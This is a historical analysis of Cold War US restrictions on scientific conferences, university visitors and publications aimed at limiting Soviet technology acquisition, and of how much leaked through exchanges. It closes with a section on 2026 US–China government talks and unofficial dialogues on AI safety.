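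### The bubble memory conference

The first dispute over a conference came in February 1980, when Carter was still president. The American Vacuum Society was about to hold an international meeting on magnetic bubble memory, the data-storage technology that Carlucci later accused a Hungarian physicist of passing to Moscow. The government told the society it needed an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries, and the society withdrew its invitations to several of them.

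That month the State Department also refused visas to eight Soviet scientists who wanted to attend a larger meeting on inertial fusion, the field in which Leonid Rudakov had embarrassed Washington in 1976. Unlike the visa refusals, which placed no duty on the organisers, the export rules made the society legally responsible for what its speakers told foreigners.

A meeting could avoid the licence requirement if it was "open", which according to Physics Today the Commerce Department took to mean that anyone could attend and that the speakers had published their material or were going to. FBI agents questioned two organisers of the society's national symposium that autumn to find out whether it met this test. The symposium went ahead because the society was going to publish the proceedings. Under this rule, a Soviet visitor needed a licence to hear about a manufacturing technique that the speaker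 had not published and did not plan to. That made some sense if officials were worried about know-how, but it also meant that an ordinary technical talk could break the law just because nobody planned to print it.

The society objected that companies rarely revealed their manufacturing methods at conferences because competitors attended. It wanted the government to exempt all talks at public meetings. John Vossen, a past president of the society, said that meetings would "just dry up" if scientific societies had to act as "cops and censors". In April 1981 Norman Ramsey, chairman of the American Institute of Physics's governing board, asked Reagan to define an open meeting more precisely and to make individual speakers responsible for complying.

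It is unclear whether the exclusion kept anything from Moscow. The Pentagon's 1985 list of Soviet acquisitions included bubble memory, but the Soviets might have obtained it before the conference.

### Restrictions on university laboratories

Officials soon applied the same reasoning to universities. In autumn 1980 the Commerce Department warned Cornell about an East European visitor whom its electrical engineers were expecting. Cornell would have to guarantee that he learned only what was already public, and would need a licence to discuss any industry- or government-sponsored research with him. The department had not forbidden the visit, but Cornell thought these conditions would be hard to enforce and unfair to the guest, so it withdrew the invitation.

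In December the Pentagon office running a programme on very fast integrated circuits wrote to its contractors that it preferred only US citizens to take part in the basic research it funded, although it did not generally control that research or its results. The presidents of Stanford, Cornell, the University of California, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology protested. They argued that the only realistic way to contain such research was to classify the whole programme, and that this would be self-defeating because most university scientists would rather change fields than work under secrecy.

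A preference for citizens would also have affected far more people than just Soviet visitors. The American Institute of Physics estimated that a third of that year's first-year physics graduate students were not US citizens. A Pentagon task force under William Perry, a former senior defence official, later recommended no controls on basic research in the programme, export licensing for some applied work, and classification for technology with only defence uses.

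### Nikolai Umnov and Stanford

In mid-December 1981 the National Academy of Sciences told four universities that the State Department wanted to restrict a visit by Nikolai Umnov, a Soviet robotics specialist. He planned to spend three months at Stanford, Wisconsin, Auburn and Ohio State under the interacademy exchange. The Associated Press' *Universities Rebuff State Department Restrictions on Soviet Visitor* (1982) lists the conditions. Umnov could study the mechanical theory of how robots walk, but not the control units or programming techniques that made robots useful in factories. He could see only what was already in the open literature and could not visit industry. Wallerstein adds that the department also wanted to keep him away from all research funded by the Defense Department, classified or not.

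The State Department could impose restrictions because it controlled Umnov's visa, and a spokeswoman said they were justified because the government was paying for the visit. But only the universities could enforce them day to day. Gerald Lieberman, Stanford's vice-provost, refused, saying that the campus was completely open to thousands of visiting scholars and that policing them would disrupt research even if Stanford had the means to do it. Wisconsin also decided to withdraw. Robert McGhee, who was due to host Umnov at Ohio State for six weeks, said he would accept the restrictions for two or three days but no longer.

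Bernard Roth, Umnov's intended host at Stanford, called the restrictions absurd. He said Americans who knew about the subject had learned from the Russians and that its military uses were very small. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist, disagreed in comments he filed with a copy of the Associated Press report. He thought Soviet researchers were mainly behind in robotics and had done substantial work only on walking machines. He also thought Stanford could have satisfied the State Department by leaving a few laboratories off Umnov's schedule and telling the people who ran them. He pointed out that Stanford already gave privileged access to companies that paid for one of its research centres.

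McCarthy's suggestion would probably have kept Umnov from picking up a particular team's know-how, but McCarthy admitted that it would not have stopped someone from telling him everything over coffee. He also explained why American hosts might tolerate an unequal exchange. He had found it flattering to be better informed than the Soviet scientists he talked to, and only later noticed that he had learned almost nothing.

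Accounts of how the dispute ended differ. Wallerstein says that the universities and the government never reached a compromise. But Senger, in *State Dept.'s Restrictions Hinder Visit by Scientist*, reported in February 1982 that the State Department had softened its terms and that Stanford had accepted them. The new terms let Umnov see academic work that researchers intended to publish or discuss in seminars, but still barred him from visiting industry. According to Ackland and Atlas, the department then refused him a visa. The two sides therefore seem to have compromised on the conditions, but Umnov could not visit under them. Stanford could refuse to police a visitor, but because the department also controlled the visa, the university had no power to insist on receiving him.

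The department made similar requests about other scientists. It asked the University of Minnesota in September 1981 to restrict Qi Yulu, a Chinese scholar interested in software, and it asked MIT to restrict Mikhail Gololobov, a Soviet scientist who worked on biology and nutrition. The National Academy of Sciences printed the correspondence. Qi's case is odd because, to improve relations with China, the US government was encouraging Chinese students to come, and about 6,000 were already in the country.

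### The papers withdrawn in San Diego

The largest intervention came in August 1982, at a conference of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers in San Diego. Scientists from 30 countries attended, including four from the Soviet Union. The Defense Department demanded that American authors withdraw their papers, and many learned of this only when they arrived. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, had to drop two papers on work the government had funded but never classified. He said everything in them came from the open literature or his own experiment.

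The number of papers withdrawn is uncertain. Ackland and Atlas reported more than 90 out of some 500, and *Science News* reported about 100. The National Academy of Sciences later put the number at more than 150 out of 626, while *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks* (Hilts, 1982) put it at more than 170. The early reports may have missed some withdrawals. The academy's figure is probably the best, since it appeared after the meeting and included the total number of papers planned.

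The Defense Department relied mainly on the arms export rules. Its spokesman, James Freeman, told *Science News* that most of the papers contained information that would help in designing military equipment, and that presenting them to Soviet and East European visitors required a licence. The department also had power over most of the authors because they either worked for the government or had done the research with Pentagon money. The Commerce Department sent the organisers a telegram hours before the meeting began, warning that speakers who disclosed "strategic" information might break its own export rules.

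Freeman blamed the late action on authors who had submitted their papers only two or three weeks beforehand. But an unnamed defence official told the magazine that enforcement had increased, partly because of the Reagan administration's attitude to releasing science to the Soviets. Both could be true, since many authors seem not to have completed the clearance their contracts required, and officials may have become less willing to overlook the lapse.

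Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, claimed that the withdrawals had averted "a significant security disaster", but did not say what the disaster would have been. One paper dealt with small shape-changing mirrors for sending laser signals by satellite to submerged submarines, so at least part of the programme had an obvious military use. But the department stopped the presentations for everyone, so American and allied scientists, as well as the four Soviet visitors, lost the chance to hear and criticise the work.

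### What the Corson panel recommended

The Corson panel published its report a month later. Its 19 members had received secret and top-secret briefings, and they included a former director of the National Security Agency, four executives from high-technology companies and two lawyers. They found no documented case in which open scientific communication had caused a critical loss, but they thought that some university research needed protection, especially in microelectronics, where academic work was moving closer to the manufacturing "recipes" that Soviet industry lacked.

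The panel thought that most university research, basic or applied, should be free of restrictions. The government should consider classifying work it funded if that work would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. Between the two lay a few "gray areas" where classification was inappropriate but limited controls might be justified. The National Academy of Sciences gives four criteria for these areas, and a technology had to meet all of them:

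- The technology is developing rapidly, and it takes only a short time to get from basic science to application.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use (has both civilian and military uses) and involves process or production-related techniques.
- Transferring it would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly nations that could also supply it have control systems as secure as the American one.

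The panel gave two examples of fields that would stay open. Research on monoclonal antibodies, proteins made to bind to one chosen target, was moving fast but offered no significant military advantage. The science of aerodynamic design mattered greatly to air forces but was changing too slowly to give the Soviet Union a near-term gain.

Hilts's newspaper summary left the alternatives out of the second and fourth criteria, which made them sound stricter than they were. A civilian process for making computer chips could qualify even if its inventors had no weapon in mind, and even if Japan had the same process, as long as Japan guarded it well.

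When a technology met all four tests, the panel would have allowed two kinds of restriction, written into research contracts in advance. The government could bar citizens of named countries from working directly on a project it funded. It could also ask to receive a manuscript when the publisher did and have 60 days to request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel did not want officials to use export rules for gray areas in government-funded university research, as they had threatened to do in the circuits programme.

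These rules would have changed the argument about Umnov. The government could have kept him off a sensitive project, and the panel accepted that the government could refuse him a visa or attach conditions to it. But a research contract could not have barred him from any room on the Stanford campus, and Stanford would not have had to watch him. The panel could accept these limits because its main worry was long stays on a research team.

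The third criterion was the hardest to apply, because officials had to predict what a Soviet design bureau could do with a technology. The panel found that the intelligence agencies had too few people who could compare American and Soviet work in a given field, and that officials in doubt would consider it safest to refuse. It wanted the White House science office to organise better assessments.

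The panel proposed that the receiving side invite at least half of the visitors under the interacademy exchange, choosing them by their publications and other evidence of ability. That would have left the Soviet Academy less able to choose travellers to fill gaps in Soviet science. In the exchange of students and young scholars, the panel wanted to exclude militarily sensitive subjects by formal agreement and reserve some places for fields in which the two countries were roughly equal.

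### Directive 189

Dale Corson told reporters that Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, was "torn" between his preference for openness and his staff's reports of large losses from universities. The restrictions continued to spread while the administration deliberated. By 1985, according to a university report excerpted in The Harvard Crimson, several departments were requiring researchers to submit papers for review before publication, even on subjects unrelated to national security.

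Scientific societies had also begun to close parts of their own meetings. The table shows four cases listed by the National Academies.

| Meeting | Date | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and process engineers, Albuquerque | October 1984 | 4 of 20 sessions open only to US citizens |
| American Astronautical Society, Palo Alto | October 1984 | A secret session on missile defence, for US citizens with security clearance |
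| Government Microcircuit Applications Conference, Las Vegas | November 1984 | Restricted attendance |
| Manufacturing engineers' meeting on composites, Anaheim | January 1985 | Proof of US citizenship required from all of the more than 500 people attending |

The secret session in Palo Alto was an ordinary use of classification. The citizenship checks went further, because they could exclude British engineers and immigrants working in American laboratories as well as Soviet visitors.

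Reagan settled the question of restricting fundamental research with National Security Decision Directive 189, issued on 21 September 1985. The directive made it federal policy to leave the products of such research unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research meant basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary work, industrial development and production. If federally funded fundamental research at a university or laboratory needed protection for national security, the government was to classify it, and agencies had to consider whether classification was needed before funding the work.

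The directive was in one way more favourable to openness than the Corson panel, because it had no middle category between classified and unrestricted work. Agencies could not invent their own restrictions for a gray area. However, Reagan had also made classification easier with his 1982 order on official secrets, which, according to Wallerstein, freed the government from having to show due cause when it classified something.

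The directive's protection was also limited. It allowed any restriction provided for by statute, including those in the export control laws. Under those laws, a professor could explain his published results to anyone but might still need a licence to teach a visitor a controlled manufacturing process. The directive covered only research that was ordinarily published, so a university that let a sponsor veto publication could lose the protection. It also did not give Soviet scientists any right to a visa.

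Later administrations kept the policy. Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in effect, and the Defense Department told its research offices to follow it in 2010. It was still official policy in the early 2020s. But because it is a presidential directive, a president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

The exception for statutes continued to cause problems. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that university associations were complaining of new limits on basic research. Donald Kennedy, who had been Stanford's president during the Umnov dispute, recalled that a Reagan order, almost certainly Directive 189, had ended the "previous bout of nonsense". By then the State Department's regulations also exempted fundamental research, but universities were unsure what the exemption still covered. The Congressional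 Research Service (2006) found that some recent publications had raised security concerns in areas that neither classification nor export controls had traditionally covered, and that the government was setting up a board to advise on dangerous biological research.

### What the controls cost, and what they stopped

Nobody measured how much the restrictions of the early 1980s slowed American science. The Corson panel found that agencies had not kept adequate records of how often controls had been justified, and that no agency was required to collect data on what the controls cost. The evidence therefore consists mostly of individual cases, many of them reported by people who opposed the controls.

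Because of the controls, Cornell lost a visitor and American engineers missed more than 150 papers in San Diego. According to an academy study that Ackland and Atlas cite, major universities declined to join the Pentagon's circuits programme because of its limits on foreigners and publication. If so, the military lost some of the researchers it was trying to recruit. But fear of the rules sometimes exceeded their effect. Larry Sumney, who ran the programme, told Physics Today in 1981 that the limits on publication had not yet affected any university, because all university work counted as basic research.

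The panel worried more about costs that are hard to observe. It thought secrecy would drive able students away from the fields that mattered most to the military and let mistakes survive because fewer people could criticise the work. It cited the transistor, whose inventors' knowledge spread freely in the early 1950s and helped American electronics companies take the lead. That example supports openness in general but does not show how much damage a few years of restricted conferences could do.

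There is even less evidence that the controls on scientific communication slowed the development of a Soviet weapon. The government could point to better results in controlling hardware. A Treasury spokesman told the *Chicago Tribune* in September 1982 that customs officers had stopped illegal sales of more than $50 million worth of sophisticated devices. Searches of travellers were less productive. In May 1982 officers detained and searched a group of Chinese graduate students waiting for a flight in New York, and apparently found nothing sensitive.

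Closing conferences probably could not have achieved much, because the Soviet evaluators themselves thought such meetings had saved little research. Soviet scientists could also read many of the results later or get them in another country, since the United States was the sole source of only a fraction of the technology Moscow wanted. Delay might still have been useful in a fast-moving field, and keeping a visitor out of a laboratory for months could have protected know-how, but officials offered no example of either.

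## How much leaked through the exchanges

Nobody knows how much military technology the Soviet Union gained from its scientific exchanges with the United States. To find out, analysts would have had to trace information from an American laboratory to a Soviet design bureau and then into a weapon, in enough cases to generalise. The Corson panel pointed out that such tracing is hard even within one country, where researchers can interview everybody involved.

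The National Academy of Sciences breaks the leakage process into four steps: a rival tries to get information, gets it, absorbs it into its own technology, and becomes militarily stronger as a result. In 1982 its panel had plenty of evidence of Soviet attempts. It also knew of individual losses, some of them serious, but none had come through open scientific communication. Its evidence on absorption was incomplete and contradictory. It had only fragments of evidence on military results, the step that mattered most to officials deciding whether to restrict exchanges.

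The evidence on exchange visitors consisted almost entirely of reports of misconduct. Deutch and colleagues, the panel members with high security clearances, ranked these by severity. In the mildest cases, a visitor strayed outside his agreed field. Next came visitors who could not account for their time, and then those who tried to get around the limits on their itineraries. The most serious cases involved plainly illegal acts, such as leaving material for an intelligence contact or trying to examine secure containers, but the panel knew of only one or two of these. The reports are evidence of attempts and perhaps of some transfers, but the panel could not connect any of them with an improved Soviet weapon.

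No one had looked hard for a connection, so the failure to find one is limited evidence that none existed. The intelligence agencies had concentrated on bigger channels, such as espionage and illegal trade, and had not yet organised their reports to allow comparisons between channels.

### The official estimates

In about 1962, the exchanges committee compared what each side had learned and judged that the Soviet Union might be slightly ahead. It did not try to estimate what share of Soviet military technology came from the visits. Officials began publishing such estimates twenty years later.

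In *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman* (1982), Inman told a Senate subcommittee that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 percent of the militarily useful technology Moscow had acquired from the West. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organisations. Only "a small percentage" came from direct exchanges between scientists and students.

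A press report of Inman's House testimony, *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology*, attributed the 70 percent to espionage. His Senate statement attributed it more broadly to everything the intelligence services collected, including by overt means. Anything a KGB officer collected while studying at an American university would have counted towards the 70 percent, so Inman's small percentage may leave out part of what came through the exchanges.

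In November 1984 the Director of Central Intelligence issued a top-secret estimate of how American space technology might reach the Soviet Union. The United States was planning joint projects with Western Europe and Japan, including a space station, and officials wanted to know whether the allies would leak the technology. The table lists this estimate with the others.

| Date | Source and purpose | What was being estimated | Finding |
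|---|---|---|---|
| About 1962 | The exchanges committee's annual review, reported by McGrath in defence of the programme | Gains and losses from US–Soviet scientific exchanges | Possibly a slight Soviet net gain, but an American gain in atomic energy |
| May 1982 | Inman, urging Congress and the allies to protect technology better | Militarily useful technology acquired from the West | About 70% through Soviet bloc intelligence services, a small percentage through scientists and students |
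| September 1982 | National Academy of Sciences, advising on controls over scientific communication | Militarily relevant American technology lost to the Soviet Union | Scientific communication was "a very small part" |
| November 1984 | Director of Central Intelligence, advising on space projects with allies | Western space technology | Scientific cooperation was one of the more significant channels, but open publications were the largest |
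| September 1985 | Office of the Secretary of Defense, arguing for tighter controls | VPK requirements fully met, worldwide | The GKNT, the Academy and the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations met about 20%, but supplied about 5% of the most significant acquisitions |

The definition of "technology" was also broad. An intelligence paper reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (1982) included materials, manufacturing equipment and finished products as well as scientific knowledge and know-how. Visiting scientists could not take manufacturing equipment home, so their share of any total that includes it will look small, however much they learned.

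### Working through the 1985 figures

The 1985 figures allow a rough calculation, although two of them are easy to confuse. In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and collectors wholly or partly met about a third of them, or nearly 1,200. Over the five years 1976–80, collectors fully met more than 3,500 requirements, or about 700 a year. The table starts from this five-year total because the 20 percent credited to the GKNT, the Academy and the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations refers only to fully met requirements.

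| Requirements | 1976–80 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met by all collectors | 3,500 | 700 |
| Share of the three bodies (about 20%) | 700 | 140 |
| Rated most significant (5–10% of all those fully met) | 175–350 | 35–70 |
| Share of the three bodies in the most significant (about 5%) | 9–18 | 2–4 |

If the 20 percent also held for partly met requirements, the three bodies would have contributed to about 230 of them a year in the early 1980s. On either basis, they supplied only a few of the items that Soviet ministries valued most. About 60 percent of the most significant acquisitions originated in the United States, though collectors did not necessarily obtain them there. If the same share applied to the three bodies, they were getting one or two important American items a year.

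Even those one or two items may not have come through exchanges. The three bodies worked worldwide, partly through trade, and shared credit with other collectors who had helped meet the same requirement. According to the Director of Central Intelligence, the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations was mainly responsible for collecting literature, through channels such as technical conferences and trade journals, so it may have achieved some of its successes simply by subscribing to publications.

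The calculation could also miss real losses. If a visiting scientist worked for the KGB or the GRU, that service probably took the credit for what he brought back. If he learned something that no Soviet engineer had thought to request, his information matched no listed requirement. The biggest gap is in know-how. The Office of the Secretary of Defense notes that most of the VPK's requests for "technology" seem to have been for hardware alone. A system that counted machines and documents was badly suited to recording what a chemist learned by working beside an expert for a year, which was the kind of loss that most worried the Corson panel.

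### Do the 1982 and 1985 findings conflict?

The Corson panel was judging losses from the American research community, while the 20 percent measures the work of three Soviet organisations in every Western country, so the 20 percent doesn't show that the panel badly underestimated the problem. The 5 percent for the most significant acquisitions is closer to the panel's question, and it fits well with Inman's small percentage.

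These findings may agree because they draw on the same documents. In 1982 Inman credited the intelligence services with about 70 percent of acquisitions, and in 1985 the Pentagon credited them with 60 to 70 percent of fully met requirements. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* later confirmed that the 1985 report contained information from Vetrov's papers. Those papers had reached Washington in 1981, so Inman could have used them too. Deutch and colleagues cited an unnamed senior official, almost certainly Inman, and said they agreed with him. The 1982 findings are therefore not independent of each other, and the 1985 finding may not be independent of them.

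It is unclear whether the panel saw Vetrov's material. Deutch and colleagues wrote that they had seen "no meaningful intelligence data" on how effectively the Soviet system directed foreign technology into military use. Yet the 1985 report is full of Soviet ministries' own assessments of what they had used and how much it had saved them. Perhaps intelligence officials kept these papers from the panel or had not finished analysing them by the summer of 1982. If the panel had read them, it might have said more about Soviet use of foreign technology, but it would probably not have changed its mind about exchanges, since even in 1985 the Pentagon had little data connecting particular visitors with military requests.

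The 1984 estimate is harder to reconcile with the panel's view. It calls scientific cooperation with the West since the mid-1960s one of the more significant ways the Soviet Union had acquired space technology, and says some of that technology was militarily significant. But the fullest example that censors left in the document involves France, which had worked with the Soviet Union on more than 75 space projects over two decades. One of these projects brought the Soviets components of PIRAMIG, an imaging system used on the Salyut 7 space station.

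Soviet engineers in that project handled foreign hardware and spent a long time working with its builders. A guest in an American university department usually had much less access to anything a space programme could use. The estimate was also meant to warn about joint projects with allies, so its drafters had reason to look closely at cooperation. Both judgements could be correct if American university exchanges leaked little and joint space engineering leaked considerably more.

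### Who had an interest in the answer

The Soviet officials behind the 1985 figures had reason to inflate them, as the later academies panel also warned. This would probably have distorted the total more than each collector's share, unless some collectors exaggerated more than others. The intelligence services may well have exaggerated more, in which case the 5 percent figure is too low.

American officials then chose which Soviet figures to publish. Caspar Weinberger presented the report two months before Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at Geneva, and said that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985), Pentagon officials denied any link with the summit and refused to say how they had obtained the Soviet estimates. Although the Pentagon used the report for publicity, the newspaper says that the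 CIA directed the study and that 22 agencies contributed to it. Robert Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, hinted at the agency's role when he sent out copies. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, he wrote that the recipient might find the unsigned report's "graphics and style familiar".

Weinberger stressed that Western technology was helping more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year, virtually all of them, but a project could count as a beneficiary if its engineers had merely used the technology to improve a component. By his own breakdown, it had raised the technical level of 66 percent of these projects and shortened or removed stages of 27 percent. It had led to new projects in only 5 percent of cases and to a change of direction in 2 percent.

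The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* describes other Pentagon estimates, which held that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could obtain the technology that export controls denied it. By the same estimates, the United States would then have to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. At both ends of the range, each dollar the Soviets saved would cost the United States $14.60, so the analysts had probably applied a fixed multiplier. The academies' panel questioned the estimates, and the Defense Department declined to supply the data behind them.

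The universities and the academies had reason to prefer a low figure. Universities wanted to publish freely and admit foreign researchers, and the National Academy of Sciences was running one of the exchanges that its own panel was judging. Inman is a better witness for a low figure because he had suggested four months earlier that scientists submit more of their papers for government review, and a large loss through scientists would have strengthened his argument. But he was also an intelligence official who wanted better defences against the KGB, so blaming it for most of the problem suited him.

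None of these people could count undetected losses, and the panel was writing too early to see the effects of recent visits. The Director of Central Intelligence estimated that a newly acquired technology usually took five to ten years to appear in a Soviet weapon, though sometimes only two or three. If Carlucci was right that Soviet nominees had only recently turned to subjects with military uses, most of the visits that worried him were still within the usual five to ten years.

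The intelligence agencies also expected the problem to grow. They thought American universities were doing more research on manufacturing processes, and that Soviet collectors would turn to campuses as governments closed other channels. The Corson panel was not convinced, replying that basic science would help the Soviet military only in the long run, and that by then Moscow could get it from other countries. However, the panel's judgement of a "very small part" covered only the years before 1982.

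### The larger channels

The Corson panel listed seventeen ways American technology could reach a rival, and academic exchange was only one. Espionage probably did more damage per item than any other. The Director of Central Intelligence concluded in the 1984 estimate that space technology obtained secretly had affected Soviet military programmes more directly than technology obtained by other means, though the Soviets had acquired much less that way.

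Nobody has shown that an exchange visitor brought home anything comparable to what two American spies gave away. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, spied for Polish intelligence between 1978 and 1981. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says his information advanced Soviet radar technology by about five years and saved several tens of millions of rubles. James Harper, an electronics engineer, used the access of his girlfriend, whom he later married, to provide dozens of documents on American missile defences.

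Illegal trade supplied more hardware than any exchange visitor could. The Director of Central Intelligence called it perhaps the most serious long-term problem, and American officials had identified some 300 companies in 30 countries that took part. In one year in the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon crystals used for chips, and 99 diffusion furnaces, which treat silicon so it can perform electronic functions. Traders may also have shipped as many as 100 million finished circuits a year to the Soviet bloc.

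According to the Pentagon, this Western manufacturing equipment, more than 2,500 major pieces in all, was largely responsible for narrowing the West's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. The later figure is shaky, because less than a year earlier the secret estimate had put the Western lead in production at anywhere from two to ten years and had found the two sides roughly level in military applications. Still, the Soviet industry had clearly advanced, and neither document attributes any of that progress to exchange visitors.

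Open publications supplied the greatest volume of information. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 Western documents that Soviet collectors obtained each year were unclassified. NASA was an especially rich source. In 1973 a Soviet aviation institute was translating hundreds of English-language documents on the Space Shuttle, and American analysts believed that Moscow decided in that year or the next to copy the orbiter with some changes. NASA published heating data from two shuttle flights in June 1982, which Soviet engineers could read without leaving Moscow. The agency thought that this release alone could save the Soviet Union $750 million in research and development.

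About 76 percent of the items that Soviet ministries prized most were probably subject to export controls, classification or some other government restriction. The National Academies estimate that about 70 percent of all acquired items came under export controls. An ordinary lecture or a survey of published work could not lawfully have provided the restricted items. A long stay in a laboratory might have revealed some of the know-how behind them, particularly if the host did not realise that the rules covered what he was explaining.

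### How well Soviet industry used what it obtained

By the ministries' own count, military research projects used about half of the Western hardware and a fifth of the documents that collectors brought back. People may have learned from the other documents without recording it, but the Soviets were clearly collecting much more paper than they could use. Deutch and colleagues were told that perhaps 100,000 people were sorting and distributing foreign technical literature, and they doubted that this was an efficient way to transfer technology.

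In *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, Alexander (1982), a RAND researcher, told the Corson panel about the obstacles. He found that Soviet weapons designers avoided untried technology because the system strongly discouraged risk-taking. Secrecy made it hard for scientists in different institutes to learn from each other. When leaders ordered engineers to copy an American device, the work usually took years because the engineers lacked the makers' know-how. Some complained that each copying project had set Soviet research back by almost as long as the copying took, though Alexander acknowledged that they might have been making excuses.

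These problems were probably worse in civilian industry. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* found that imports for defence and energy usually received special handling and entered use quickly, while most other sectors had long delays. Although the Soviet state asked scientists to bring back know-how, it prevented many of its engineers from getting it directly. Officials often kept factory managers from talking to foreign suppliers, so the factories installed equipment badly.

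Even with the machines, a Soviet chip factory could lack much of what it needed. In 1984 American analysts estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the chips made by major Soviet military producers worked. If Soviet visitors had learned how to manufacture chips in the United States, that knowledge had not solved the problem. But they would have had little chance to learn mass production in a university laboratory, so the low yields are weaker evidence of how much they learned about the research that precedes it.

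The ministries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs during 1976–80, while the VPK's purchasing fund would have come to about 2.5 billion over the same five years. If the VPK spent the whole fund, it spent more than the ministries saved on research. It could still have considered the money well spent, because the reported savings excluded capital costs and some of the purchases made weapons better or got them built sooner.

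Alexander's findings also suggest how exchanges could have helped the military without leaving a trace. Civilian scientists did most of their military work before a weapon entered formal development, when they tested new ideas so that cautious designers could use them with less risk. Accounts from émigré scientists suggested that almost half the Academy's institutes had taken part in military research, and the Director of Central Intelligence found that the number of Academy workers doing it had grown more than fivefold in twenty years. A visitor's knowledge could therefore have entered a Soviet project early and become impossible to distinguish from his colleagues' ideas by the time a weapon appeared.

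Western attention could also change Soviet priorities without revealing anything new. Leonid Rudakov, who lectured American physicists on fusion in 1976, told one of them that an American magazine article on beam weapons had mentioned him by name. He said that high Soviet officials had noticed, and that his project had received full funding after a period of doubt. "I no longer have to make neutrons to survive," he said. Alexander heard the story from the American, and Rudakov may have been joking. But Soviet scientists often cited Western work to justify their own, a benefit that would not appear in a count of stolen documents.

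### The net balance

Soviet visitors probably took home more useful science than American visitors did. Deutch and colleagues found that the flow of information favoured the Soviet side, as one would expect when the United States led in most fields. They did not think Soviet intelligence tasking had caused this. The imbalance was greatest in exchanges of less experienced people. Senior scientists on the two sides learned closer to equal amounts, although Soviet briefing and selection may still have given Moscow some advantage.

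The military loss was probably small compared with what the Soviet Union gained from spies, illegal trade and open publications. The strongest evidence is that officials who wanted tighter controls attributed only a small share of the loss to exchanges, and that the Soviet ministries gave the Academy, the GKNT and the State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations little credit for their most valuable acquisitions. The absolute size of the loss is much harder to estimate. A few long-term visitors could have learned know-how that saved a weapons programme years of work, and neither the VPK's records nor American intelligence would necessarily have shown it. But no one has produced a case in which this happened.

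The United States gained military information too, including what its scientists reported about Soviet technology after their trips. Nobody estimated the value of those reports in dollars or man-years, so it cannot be subtracted from Soviet savings. The exchanges committee compared both sides' gains in the early 1960s and found them nearly even. But as McGrath noted, its annual comparison left out the cultural exchanges, so the United States may have gained more from the agreements as a whole even if the Soviets gained slightly more in science.

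## What the record implies for US–China exchanges on AI safety

In autumn 2026 the American and Chinese governments were holding talks on AI and setting up a way to warn each other of accidents. They had no equivalent of the Lacy–Zarubin agreement, which set the number of visitors and the fields of research. Most contact between American and Chinese AI researchers took place outside government programmes, in universities, companies and unofficial meetings.

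### The government dialogue

The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even so, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that the two governments had cooperated on AI much less than their academics and companies had.

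Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing, reported that the talks opened in the United States in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

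Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, although the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The channel's purpose is still unclear. An investment manager quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the channel.

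In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that each government would quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), by the Azerbaijani agency Report. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The governments set the next round of talks for 27 November.

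When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent later said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this appeared in no written statement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

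Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and Chinese ministries objected. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, a dispute over chips could easily delay it. During the Cold War, the US and Soviet academies of sciences at least had their own agreement, although political crises disrupted that too.

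### Unofficial meetings and limits on travel

The best-known unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Western and Chinese scientists have discussed the dangers of advanced AI since 2023 and issued joint statements. At the 2024 meeting in Venice, participants recommended research on how to verify claims about AI systems. These meetings last a few days and nobody works in a foreign laboratory, so they resemble Cold War conferences more than the long research stays that worried the Corson panel.

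According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers also write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. Most American papers on AI safety, however, have no foreign co-author.

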